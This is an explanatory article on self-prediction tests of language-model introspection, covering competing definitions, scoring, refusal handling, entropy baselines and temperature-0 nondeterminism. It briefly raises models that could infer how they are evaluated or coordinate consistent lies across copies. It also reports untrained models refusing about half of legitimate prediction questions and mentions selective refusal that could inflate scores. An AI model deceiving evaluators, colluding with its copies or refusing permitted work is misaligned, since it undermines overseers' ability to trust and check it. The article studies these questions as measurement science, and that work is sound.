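# Measuring introspection in language models by self-prediction, and why output entropy must be controlled

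## What self-prediction tests try to find out

Self-prediction tests measure how accurately a language model can predict some feature of its own response to a prompt. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) illustrate the method in *Looking Inward* with the prompt "What is the next country: France, Japan, Portugal". They ask the model what the second character of its response to this prompt would be. In a separate conversation, they give the same model the prompt itself. If it outputs "Somalia", the correct prediction was "o".

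Knowledge of geography is little help here. The three countries follow no obvious rule, so the list has no correct continuation. A different model might continue it with "China", which would make "h" the right letter. The score therefore depends on the habits of one model, the target model. Its output on the bare prompt is its object-level behaviour, and the question that begins with "suppose" is a hypothetical question. The second character is a behaviour property, meaning a feature of the output that anyone can check. The predictor is whatever makes the prediction. In self-prediction the target is its own predictor, but another model or a fixed rule such as "always guess *a*" can also be used as the predictor on the same items.

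Researchers run these tests to look for privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside predictor with the same evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger to explain the human version. People know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it from their faces, words or a physiological measurement. Researchers still dispute whether language models have anything comparable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

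### Temperature, finetuning and entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

Temperature controls how the program picks a token from the model's probabilities. In an example from Binder and colleagues, a model has to name an animal and gives "cat" a probability of 60%, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. At temperature 0 the program takes the most likely token, so the output is always "cat". At temperature 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "bear" comes up about 30% of the time. For any other temperature T, the program in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If each animal is a single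 token, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. Binder and colleagues check most predictions against the output at temperature 0, where each prompt has a single output to predict. They also test whether a model can predict its spread of answers at temperature 1. In the animal example, a perfect prediction would give a 70% probability that the second character is "a", since "cat" and "bat" share it.

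Finetuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine the probabilities the model computes for text. In self-prediction training, the examples are hypothetical questions about the model itself, paired with the correct answers. The same weights produce the object-level behaviour, so finetuning can change the outputs that the model is supposed to predict. A model that used to continue the list of countries with "Somalia" may continue it with "China" after finetuning, which makes its old self-prediction wrong.

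Entropy measures how varied a set of outputs is. If the possible answers have probabilities p, their entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the answers. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. With a fair coin each side contributes 0.5 × 1, which makes 1 bit. With a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, heads contributes 0.8 × 0.32 and tails 0.2 × 2.32, which makes about 0.72 bits. The figure depends on what one counts: the animal answers above have an entropy of 1.30 bits, but their second characters have only 0.88.

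A predictor that always guesses a target's most common answer will be right 80% of the time if the target behaves like the weighted coin, and 50% of the time if it behaves like the fair one. A model whose answers vary little can therefore score high on self-prediction without any introspection.

### Three definitions of introspection

Many papers in this field call their subject introspection but define the word differently. Philosophers have traditionally used it to mean direct access to one's own mind that nobody else has. Others doubt that people have such access, and think people infer their own mental states much as they infer those of others.

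Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, side with the doubters for the purpose of studying models. They propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process leads from that state or mechanism to the report. They applied the definition to Google's Gemini models. When they asked for a short poem about elephants and a description of the creative process, the description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. They conclude that the model was imitating how human writers describe their work. The report does not meet their definition because it had no relevant causal connection to what had happened inside the model.

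Comșa and Shanahan accept their other case as a minimal example of introspection. They asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then to judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote a plain remark about the largest land animals and answered "low"; at a high temperature, it wrote something florid about stampeding hordes and answered "high". The reports were accurate and causally linked to the temperature, which affected the style of the sentence and, through it, the answer. Comșa and Shanahan offer these as illustrations, without a success rate, and note that the model's judgement is not always right.

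Binder and colleagues define introspection as self-knowledge that a model could not have learned from its training data. A model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly when asked, and a stronger model with the first model's training data does not report it when asked the same question. This excludes the fact that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6, which many models can work out. It also excludes GPT-4o's true statement "I am GPT-4o", which probably appears in its finetuning data or its prompt. Whether "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" could be introspective depends on the training data. If the data contained many corrections of the model's failed multiplications, another model could draw the same conclusion from them, but if it contained none, the report could be introspective.

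The definition does not specify how the model accesses the fact. It is also hard to apply exactly, because it requires an outside predictor that has all of the target's training data. Binder and colleagues instead give the outside predictor examples of the target's behaviour, assuming that this is roughly equivalent for the task. If that assumption is wrong, the outside predictor has less information than the definition requires, and the target's advantage will look larger than it should.

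Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) replied directly to Comșa and Shanahan in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They compare the temperature case to a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone used on them while they slept, and announces that they have a fever. The announcement is correct and the fever caused it, but nobody would call it introspection. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it gives information about a model's internal states more reliably than any method that needs the same or less computation and is open to a third party without special knowledge. Without the limit on computation, almost nothing a model reported about itself would qualify, because someone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power could in principle recover any internal quantity.

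The temperature report meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition but fails this one, because anyone who reads the sentence about stampeding hordes can guess that the temperature was high, using no more computation than the model did. Song and colleagues ran this comparison on newer models and found no advantage for self-report. The definition in *Looking Inward* doesn't settle the case, because it doesn't specify whether the stronger model also gets to read the sentence. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) considers that definition too weak because it doesn't rule out what a model can infer by reading its own outputs. The philosopher Daria Zakharova raises a similar objection on different grounds in *Missing the Subject*, arguing that a person who introspects cannot be mistaken about *whose* state it is, whereas the text from which Gemini judged its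 temperature could equally support a judgement about some other system.

Self-prediction does not easily fit Song and colleagues' definition. A third party who is allowed to query the target can run the prompt about France, Japan and Portugal and read off the second character. This takes little computation, and at temperature 0 it should almost never give the wrong answer. Taken literally, the definition would exclude even perfect self-prediction. Yet Song and colleagues cite the results of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged self-access, which makes sense only if the third party may study the target's past behaviour but may not run it on the test item. Any claim about privileged access depends on a rule of this kind about what the third party may see and do.

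Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, would reserve the word "introspection" for access to internal states and call the ability to predict one's own responses self-modeling or self-knowledge. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also want more than privileged access. They require a model to form representations *about* its own states, and point out that it could predict its answer by privately computing it, without any such representation. These objections are more to the name than to the measurement. A self-prediction test can still show whether a model predicts itself better than outsiders can.

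### Why researchers want the measurement

Self-prediction tests ask questions whose answers are easy to check. When a model describes its goals or feelings, there is usually nothing to compare the description with. Researchers therefore use questions with known answers to find out whether a model's statements about itself depend on the facts about that model at all. The predictions have no practical use of their own because, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who wants to know what a model does with a prompt can run the model on it.

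Goals and dispositions are the more immediate concern. Training can give a model tendencies that its developers did not intend and could not easily have inferred from the training data; Binder and colleagues mention the vindictive persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed. If models could report such tendencies reliably, developers could ask about them before release. But a model with detailed knowledge of its own dispositions might also work out how its developers evaluate it, and two copies of a model might tell consistent lies without communicating, each by predicting what the other would say. Measuring this ability is therefore as useful to people worried about deception as to people hoping for transparency.

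Scientists learn about pain and conscious experience in humans largely by asking. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) do not think this works with current language models. The training text is full of people describing their pains and desires, and the human raters whose preferences shape a model may reward or discourage such statements, so the output "I am in pain" is weak evidence of pain. They propose training models on many questions about themselves that have known answers, in the hope that whatever makes those answers accurate will carry over to questions about states that matter morally. They add that such results will not persuade anyone already convinced that an AI system cannot be conscious.

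Developers already collect self-reports of this sort. The system card released with Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) lists model welfare among the subjects assessed. According to *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), Anthropic's system cards combine interviews with numerical self-ratings, and stress that the reports may primarily reflect training pressures. Other work supports that caution. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that changes in framing can shift what models say about themselves, and warns against taking claims such as "our AI reports being content" at face value. *Don't Ask* (2026) compares models' numerical ratings of their feelings with signals in their internal activations and finds that the ratings are not specific to a single affective state.

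Models' own disclaimers do not settle whether they can introspect. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, relays Anthropic's finding that this later model calls its self-reports unreliable 97% of the time, on the ground that it cannot introspect. That disclaimer is also a self-report, and training could have produced it whether or not it is true, so asking the model again will not show whether it is.

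Self-prediction tests can check at least some of what models say about themselves. How far the results extend to goals and feelings is a separate question, and the early evidence is not encouraging. Binder and colleagues tested models on a broader set of self-knowledge questions and found that self-prediction training improved performance on one closely related task but did not consistently help on the rest.

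## How a self-prediction question is built and scored

Binder and colleagues used the same procedure to produce thousands of questions, including the one about France, Japan and Portugal. They first run the bare prompt at temperature 0 with a format instruction, such as to reply with only a single number, and a program stores the behaviour property of the output. They then ask the hypothetical question in a new conversation. Some of their examples begin with "Suppose you were asked the following", others with "Previously, you were asked the following question", although the new conversation contains no earlier exchange. Each ends with a question about the property, a short illustration (for a response of "abc", the answer would be "b") and an instruction to reply with that character only. The score is the percentage of predictions that match the stored property.

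The new conversation is necessary because a model that could still see its first answer could just copy a letter from it. A shared conversation can also make other self-reports look more accurate. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared models' self-reports with their behavior, both within one session and across separate sessions. The agreement was weaker across separate sessions. It disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but hardly changed for honesty.

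Binder and colleagues also forbid chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, because they expected basic introspective abilities not to depend on it. The ban also prevents a model from writing out "Somalia" first and then just reading off the second letter. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) likewise forbid chain of thought in a newer test from *Me, Myself, and π*, where models predict the word at a given position in their response, up to the tenth.

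Even at temperature 0, OpenAI's models sometimes give different outputs to the same prompt, probably because of how the company's servers process requests in batches. No model can predict this variation, so the highest achievable score is somewhat below 100%.

### Properties and datasets

The main experiments use properties of the output that a short program can compute. Some questions ask for the first, second or third character or word. Others ask whether the output starts with a vowel or, if it is a number, whether it is even or odd. For multiple-choice prompts, the question may be whether the target would pick one of a given set of options, such as "either B or D"; if the target picked A, the right answer is "no". For the last property, ethical stance, the prompt offers two courses of action, and the model has to predict whether it would choose, say, the more wealth-seeking one. Scoring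 this requires a key that records which option that is, but no interpretation of free text.

These questions vary widely in difficulty. Random guessing gets half the vowel questions right and almost none of those about the first word, so an average over all the properties means little without a baseline.

Binder and colleagues took the prompts from twelve datasets, which they chose because different models respond to them differently. They used six for self-prediction training and held out the other six for testing.

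| Type of prompt | Training datasets | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a sentence | Wikipedia ("Early in 1931, the") | Stories ("As the sun set behind the mountains,") |
| Continue a sequence | Countries ("France, Japan, Portugal"); colours ("red, blue, green") | Animals ("sheep, lion, cow"); English words ("apple, book, cat") |
| Choose a course of action | Wealth-seeking (raise prices or spare the customers); power-seeking (secretly monitor employees or respect their privacy) | Myopic reward (cut corners for this quarter's profits or keep up standards); survival instinct (save yourself or help others) |
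| Answer an exam question | ARC, a set of science questions (what do cells break down to produce energy?) | MMLU, questions from many subjects (how many homomorphisms are there from Z to Z₂?) |

The even-or-odd property needs number sequences, which appear among the paper's examples but in neither list of six.

Every held-out dataset resembles a training dataset, and the models are asked about the same properties in both. A model might train on predicting the second character of Wikipedia completions and then be tested on the second character of animal names. A good score on the held-out datasets therefore shows that the model can apply a familiar question to unfamiliar prompts, which rules out simple memorisation. It does not show that the model can answer new kinds of questions about itself. Another weakness is that the exam questions, unlike the sequences, have correct answers, so a predictor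 that knows the subject can often guess what a capable target will choose.

### Is the hypothetical only a rephrasing?

The simplest hypothetical question would ask a model for the whole output it would give to a prompt. The model could get this right by ignoring the hypothetical part and just answering the prompt, so a correct answer would show only that the extra words did not disturb its output. Asking for a property of the output, such as its second character, prevents this because "Somalia" would then be a wrong answer. The model has to arrive at "Somalia" without writing it down and then work out the letter. In an online discussion of the paper, the researchers said that models do much better when they only have to reproduce the output. GPT-3.5 reproduces its own outputs fairly well but struggles to extract a property from them.

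Some readers in that discussion argued that a similar shortcut remains. They suspected that finetuning teaches a model to ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and treat the rest as an ordinary question, such as "What is the second letter of the next country after France, Japan and Portugal?" To answer, the model must work out the country and then find its second letter, without writing out the first step, but it needs no knowledge of itself. Models can do the same with public facts, such as naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". On this view, a model predicts itself better than other models do because it answers nearly the same question twice.

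The researchers replied that "Somalia" and "o" are different answers, so the second question cannot be a mere rewording of the first. This does not answer the objection, which already allows for the extra step of getting from "Somalia" to "o". The researchers also pointed out that models predict themselves poorly before finetuning, which would be strange if the hypothetical were just a paraphrase. The objectors replied that, before finetuning, models may process the hypothetical in a complicated way that leads to errors, and that finetuning then teaches them to ignore it.

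In their better reply, they conceded that the words "if you were asked" may not matter. Any two capable models can work out who Bill Clinton's mother was, but nothing in the list of countries determines what comes after Portugal, so a model that silently computes "Somalia" is relying on a fact about itself, even if it does not treat it as one. This seems right to the extent that models differ in their answers. A control condition could test the rest of the objection by asking for the second letter of the next country without mentioning the model's response. If a finetuned model did equally well on this, the hypothetical wording would make no difference. The score would still measure whether the model can compute a property of its output without producing that output, a process called self-simulation, and the remaining disagreement would be about whether to call that introspection.

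### How refusals affect the score

Models do not always answer in the required form. When asked to predict themselves, they may respond that a language model cannot do that, or give a whole word where the question calls for one character. If the target's response to the bare prompt is non-compliant, Binder and colleagues drop the item, because no prediction about it could be right. If the prediction is non-compliant, they keep the item and count the prediction as wrong, because otherwise a model could raise its score by refusing selectively, although they say they never saw this happen.

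Most models comply with the bare prompts. Finetuned models also comply with most hypothetical questions, but models without finetuning refuse about half of them, which can lower their scores considerably.

Suppose a test starts with 1,000 prompts and the target gives a non-compliant response to 40 of them, which leaves 960 items. Before training, the model refuses to make a prediction on 480 of these. It answers the other 480 and gets 240 right, so its score is 240/960, or 25%, although it was right on half of the questions it answered. After training, it answers all 960 and is still right on half, so its score is 480/960, or 50%. The score doubled because the model stopped refusing, while its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed the same.

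Leaving out the refusals would give the untrained model 50%, but that figure could still be misleading if the model refused mainly the hard questions or mainly the easy ones. If it had answered the remaining 480, its overall accuracy could have been anywhere from 25% to 75%. Reporting both the refusal rate and the accuracy on the questions the model answered would be most informative.

Binder and colleagues say the details of the filtering don't affect most of their main results, because finetuned models rarely refuse. This is true of comparisons between finetuned models, but the details do matter when comparing a model before and after training, or an untrained model with the mode baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the target's most common answer to that type of question. A fixed guess never refuses, so counting refusals as wrong lowers only the model's score. If the mode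 baseline in the invented example were 40%, the untrained model would score below it, at 25%, with refusals counted as wrong, but above it on the questions it answered.

### Properties that models failed to predict

In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their own longer responses. Models had to predict the main character's name in a detective story of about 500 words, and whether a short paragraph on photosynthesis would have 1 to 10 words, 11 to 20, or more than 20. When the prompt was to write a strongly positive or negative film review of less than 100 words, they had to predict which it would be. Most models did no better than the mode baseline on properties like these.

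The researchers suspect that these answers depend on too much text. A language model produces each token in one run through its network, called a forward pass. The model isn't allowed to write anything before it answers a hypothetical question, so it has to work out the relevant part of its response in a single pass. It may be able to do this for the first word of a sentence, but probably not for a whole story. One result from the main experiments fits this explanation. Even after training, GPT-4o did not beat the baseline at predicting the third word of its output, which depends on the two words before it.

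The explanation is less convincing for reviews and lengths. A critic in the online discussion observed that people who dislike violent films can predict they will give one a bad review without composing the review in their heads. A model that knew its own tastes should be able to do the same, so its failure suggests that it lacks this general self-knowledge or cannot use it. The question about length may not be a useful test. If nearly every response is longer than 20 words, the mode baseline is close to 100% and even an excellent predictor can barely beat it.

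Binder and colleagues left properties that no model could predict out of their main evaluation, because such properties can't show whether a model predicts itself better than other models do. Their average scores therefore cover only properties that models had a reasonable chance of predicting, and are little evidence of how well models predict themselves in general.

### Two kinds of self-consistency

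Researchers use "self-consistency" to mean two things. Self-prediction tests measure report-behaviour consistency, which is agreement between what a model says it would do and what it does. The other meaning is sampling consistency, which is agreement among a model's repeated outputs to the same prompt. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) discusses earlier work on both under the same heading.

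Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) describe an early version of such a test in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*. They call a model hypothetically consistent if its answer to a prompt is equivalent to its answer when asked what it *would* say to that prompt. They showed each model the beginning of a Wikipedia passage or an everyday conversation and asked it to pick its own continuation from five options, each one to six words long. The other four options were the real text and three continuations from other models, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

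Three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than that. The largest version, davinci-003, scored between 26% and 31% on Wikipedia and between 30% and 37% on conversations. GPT-4 reached 59.9% on conversations when the continuations were six words long, but only 17.9% to 27.4% on Wikipedia. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

Chen and colleagues shuffled the options, so always picking the same letter scores 20% however repetitive the target's outputs are. This is an advantage over questions about properties. But a model could also score well by picking the most fluent continuation if it wrote better than the models it was compared with. GPT-4 was compared with the three smaller versions of GPT-3, which may explain part of its score.

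Chen and colleagues also tested compositional consistency, which means that a model's final answer stays the same when one step of a problem is replaced with the model's own answer to that step. A model that answers "6" to 2 × 3 should give the same result for (2 × 3) + (6/2) as for 6 + (6/2). Both davinci-003 and GPT-4 were consistent less than half the time on arithmetic problems. In 90% of the failures, the model had solved the smaller step correctly.

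To predict the second letter of its answer, the model has to anticipate "Somalia" and then find the same second letter in the anticipated word as it would in the written one. A wrong prediction can come from either step, and spelling is a likely source of errors because models work with tokens rather than single letters. Asking the model directly for the second character of "Somalia" would help identify which step failed.

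The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues released in 2024, contains a closely related task called Predict Tokens, in which models predict parts of their own output. Lindsey describes the early results as somewhat good for several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4. In tests by Binder and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 0.26 on this task. Self-prediction training raised its score to 0.41, while a version finetuned on similar exercises that did not require introspection stayed at 0.26.

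Sampling consistency requires no prediction, only repetition. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, put twelve questions to a Gemini model 30 times each at a temperature of 0.7. They had a language model reduce every response to its core claim and converted each claim into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Thirty responses form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. For each pair they computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, and defined

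instability = 1 − (average similarity of the 435 pairs)

Four questions had checkable answers, such as a derivative or a proof that the square root of two is irrational, and their average instability was 0.105. Four were open philosophical questions, such as one about free will, and averaged 0.192. The last four asked the model about its own subjective experience, after an instruction to attend to its own processing, and averaged 0.343.

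The model's descriptions of its experience varied more than its views on free will, but the reason is unclear. Only the questions about experience came with the preparatory message, and that message may have caused some of the variation. Cosine similarity also does not cleanly separate a change of opinion from a change of wording. Even a perfectly stable answer about subjective experience could be false, since the study does not compare the reports with the facts.

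A model can score high on either kind of consistency and low on the other. Suppose it always continues "France, Japan, Portugal" with "Somalia" and always predicts that the second character will be "h". Its sampling consistency is perfect, but every prediction is wrong. Suppose instead that at temperature 1 it continues a number sequence with 2, 4, 6 or 8, each a quarter of the time, and always predicts an even number. Two of its outputs match only 25% of the time, but every prediction is right.

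Models' self-reports on questionnaires can be stable but inaccurate. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models 300 questions about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests, and repeated each question 30 times. The models' self-descriptions barely changed between runs, with correlations of at least 0.965. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' actual responses, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the self-descriptions. Noise in the ratings limited the highest possible correlation to between 0.55 and 0.78, still far above 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded. The questions were about broad traits, so the result does not show how well these models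 would predict their response to a particular prompt.

*AgentHabit* (2026) found a closer match for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Fourteen models answered multiple-choice questions about 23 aspects of their typical behaviour, ten times each. A model's most frequent answer matched its most frequent behaviour in 50.9% of cases, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because if most models behave alike on some aspect, a predictor that always names the usual behaviour would beat 33.3% without knowing anything about the particular model.

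## How output entropy raises or lowers the score

Two kinds of variety in a target's outputs affect its self-prediction score. Across-prompt entropy is how much the answers vary over the whole set of prompts. If it is low, a predictor can score well without any information about individual prompts. Within-prompt entropy is how much the answers vary when researchers repeat a single prompt. If it is high, even the best possible predictor will often be wrong.

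### The floor and the ceiling

Let X be a prompt picked at random from the test, and Y the behaviour property of the target's output, such as "even" or "odd". Then p(y) is the share of outputs with property y over the whole test, and p(y|x) is that share when the target gets the same prompt x many times.

A predictor that knows nothing about individual prompts can do no better than the mode baseline, so the share of the most common answer sets the floor:

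floor = max p(y)

A bad predictor can still score below the floor, but anyone who knows the target's favourite answer can reach it. A perfect predictor knows p(y|x) for every prompt but has to commit to one answer each time. Its best choice is the most common answer to that prompt, so its score is

ceiling = average over all prompts of max p(y|x)

The ceiling can't be lower than the floor, because a perfect predictor could always fall back on the target's favourite answer.

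Across-prompt entropy, H(Y), is the entropy of p(y). Within-prompt entropy, H(Y|X), is the entropy of p(y|x) averaged over the prompts. The difference between them is the mutual information,

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

which is how many bits the prompt reveals about the answer. It measures everything there is to know about the target's answers to particular prompts, beyond its overall habits. Four invented targets, each continuing number sequences, show how the quantities fit together.

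| How the target answers | H(Y) | H(Y\|X) | I(X;Y) | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even on 80% of prompts, and the same each time a prompt is repeated | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 80% | 100% |
| Even on 50% of prompts, and the same each time a prompt is repeated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Usually even on half the prompts and usually odd on the rest, with 10% exceptions | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 50% | 90% |
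| Even or odd at random on every prompt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The last three targets have the same across-prompt entropy, but one is perfectly predictable and another is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Measuring only how much a model's answers vary over the test therefore does not show how much of that variation can be predicted.

A target with H(Y) bits of across-prompt entropy has an accuracy floor of at least 2 to the power −H(Y), so low entropy guarantees a high floor. But two targets with equal entropy can have different floors. For example, four equally common answers have an entropy of 2 bits and a floor of 25%. One answer with a share of 50% and four others with 12.5% each also have an entropy of 2 bits, but the floor is 50%.

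Accuracy can also miss knowledge that a predictor has. Suppose a target answers "even" 60% of the time on half the prompts and 90% of the time on the other half. The prompt carries about 0.09 bits of information about the answer, but "even" is always the best guess, so the floor and the ceiling are both 75%. A predictor that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart would score no higher than one that can't, unless researchers ask for probabilities.

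### Two models with different floors

Suppose model A answers "even" on 80% of prompts and predicts its own answers with 82% accuracy, while model B answers "even" on 50% of prompts and predicts its own answers with 70% accuracy. Both models give the same answer whenever a prompt is repeated, so the maximum possible accuracy is 100% for each.

On raw accuracy, A leads by 12 points. But always guessing "even" would have scored 80% on A and 50% on B, so A gained 2 points over its mode baseline and B gained 20. A also had less room to improve. Dividing each gain by the distance from floor to ceiling gives

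A: (82 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0.10

B: (70 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.40

On this measure, B does four times as well as A. The result also depends on the ceiling. If B's answers varied enough to lower its ceiling to 90%, the same 70% score would cover half of the available room.

Binder and colleagues use the same figure of 80% even numbers to explain their baseline, and they count any self-prediction that does not beat it as a failure. That is a sensible minimum, but a small gain over the baseline does not prove that a model knows little about itself. In a test with 1,000 prompts, A gives 800 even answers and 200 odd ones, and it can reach 820 correct predictions in different ways. It might correctly predict all 800 even answers and only 20 of the odd ones, or 700 of the even answers and 120 of the odd ones. In the second case it recognises 60% of its odd answers, while always predicting "even"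 would recognise none, but it also wrongly predicts "odd" for 100 even answers. Its predictions then carry about 0.13 bits of information about its answers, slightly more than B's 0.12 if B is equally accurate on even and odd. Researchers can correct scores for entropy in several ways, and different corrections can rank A and B differently.

### Coarser questions

The ceiling depends on which property of the output the predictor has to predict. In the earlier animal example, the output is "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A predictor with these exact probabilities should always guess "cat", which is right 60% of the time. To predict only the second character, it should always guess "a", which is right 70% of the time.

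A predictor might instead draw its guess at random from the true probabilities. It would then say "cat" 60% of the time and be right on 60% of those occasions, and likewise for the other animals:

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

For the second character, the sum is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. This sum of squares is also the target's sampling consistency, the chance that two of its outputs match.

| Question about the output | Answers | Entropy in bits | Best guess | Random draw |
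|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which word is it? | cat 60%, bear 30%, bat 10% | 1.30 | 60% | 46% |
| What is its first character? | c 60%, b 40% | 0.97 | 60% | 52% |
| What is its second character? | a 70%, e 30% | 0.88 | 70% | 58% |
| Does it start with a vowel? | no 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The predictor has the same knowledge in every row, but its score rises because the coarser questions count different outputs as the same answer. Merging answers can never lower either accuracy, but it does not always raise both. The first character is no easier to guess than the word, because neither of the other words starts with the "c" of "cat". A model that scores 70% on second characters and 60% on whole words may therefore have the same self-knowledge in both cases.

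The last two columns also show that the predictor's own temperature affects its score. A model with perfectly accurate probabilities for the second character scores 70% at temperature 0 but only 58% at temperature 1.

Taking the target's output at temperature 0 removes the variation but can introduce a different problem. For example, another model might give the single-token words "cat", "bear" and "hen" probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. Its output at temperature 0 is always "cat", so the correct second character is "a". But the most probable second character is "e", at 60%, because "bear" and "hen" share it. A model that reported its own probabilities perfectly would answer "e" and get no credit. To be right, it has to predict the most likely word first and then find that word's second character.

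### Variation at temperature 0

In theory, a target model at temperature 0 always gives the same output to the same prompt, so its within-prompt entropy is zero and the ceiling on the score is 100%. The outputs of hosted models often vary even at temperature 0, which Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces to rounding.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds up numbers inside the model. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. This usually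 doesn't change the output, but if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can make the model pick the other one, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common full response appeared only 78 times, so a predictor of the whole response could have been right at most 7.8% of the time. A predictor of the second character could have been right every time. When the company used software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests instead of 26.

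This suggests that short outputs are fairly safe, but self-prediction prompts may be unusually fragile. For example, after "France, Japan, Portugal", several countries may be almost tied for the first token.

Many newer models do not allow temperature 0. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), users cannot control the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-5-series reasoning models. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) tested seven commercial models, each through two online services. Eight of the fourteen combinations rejected temperature 0, and four accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Only the older Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0. Naphade and colleagues' prompt asks a model to predict a word of its response "at temperature 0", so the correct answer cannot be obtained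 for models that cannot run at that setting.

Suzuki sent each combination 70 prompts, five times a day on two consecutive days. Each prompt asked the model to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement and to answer with one of three labels. In twelve of the fourteen combinations, the label changed for at least one prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its label on 4 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's service, but on none through Amazon's. One Gemini model gave the same labels all day and then changed one or two the next day, which matters if researchers collect the object-level behaviour and the predictions on different days. Labels usually became less stable when Suzuki set the models that allowed it to their lowest level of reasoning. Suzuki wrote the preprint for a company that builds a more reproducible alternative, and the prompts were much longer than those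 in self-prediction tests, so the exact rates may not apply to those tests.

In other tests, models also differed in how much their output varied at temperature 0. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that about 24% of repeated runs at this setting produced distinct outputs for GPT-4o mini, compared with 9% for a small Llama model. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), AI agents answered 20 questions five times each. At temperature 0, a larger Llama model took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same sequence every time. GPT-5 averaged 1.4 sequences at a listed temperature of 0, but that figure hardly changed at higher temperatures, so the setting may have had no effect. Gemini still repeated itself in more than 99% of runs at temperature 0.7, until the researchers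 changed a second sampling setting.

Researchers can estimate the ceiling by repeating each bare prompt. If two outputs to the same prompt match with average probability s, the ceiling lies between s and √s. In Suzuki's test, two labels from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, accessed through Microsoft's Azure, differed 13.7% of the time, so s = 0.863 and a perfect predictor of a single label would score between 86% and 93%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, accessed through Anthropic's service, the range is 97% to 98%.

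Estimating the ceiling by counting the most common answer in a few repeats is less reliable, because it makes the target look too predictable. If a target answers "even" or "odd" at random, the more common answer in five runs will appear at least three times. On average it will account for 69% of the runs, although the true ceiling is 50%. With a single run, every target appears to have a ceiling of 100%.

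### Long outputs

The entropy of a whole output is the sum of what each token adds, given the tokens before it:

H(Y₁, …, Yₙ) = H(Y₁) + H(Y₂|Y₁) + … + H(Yₙ|Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁)

Small uncertainties therefore accumulate. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at every step, the most likely text of 100 tokens appears 37% of the time, and the most likely text of 500 tokens appears less than 1% of the time.

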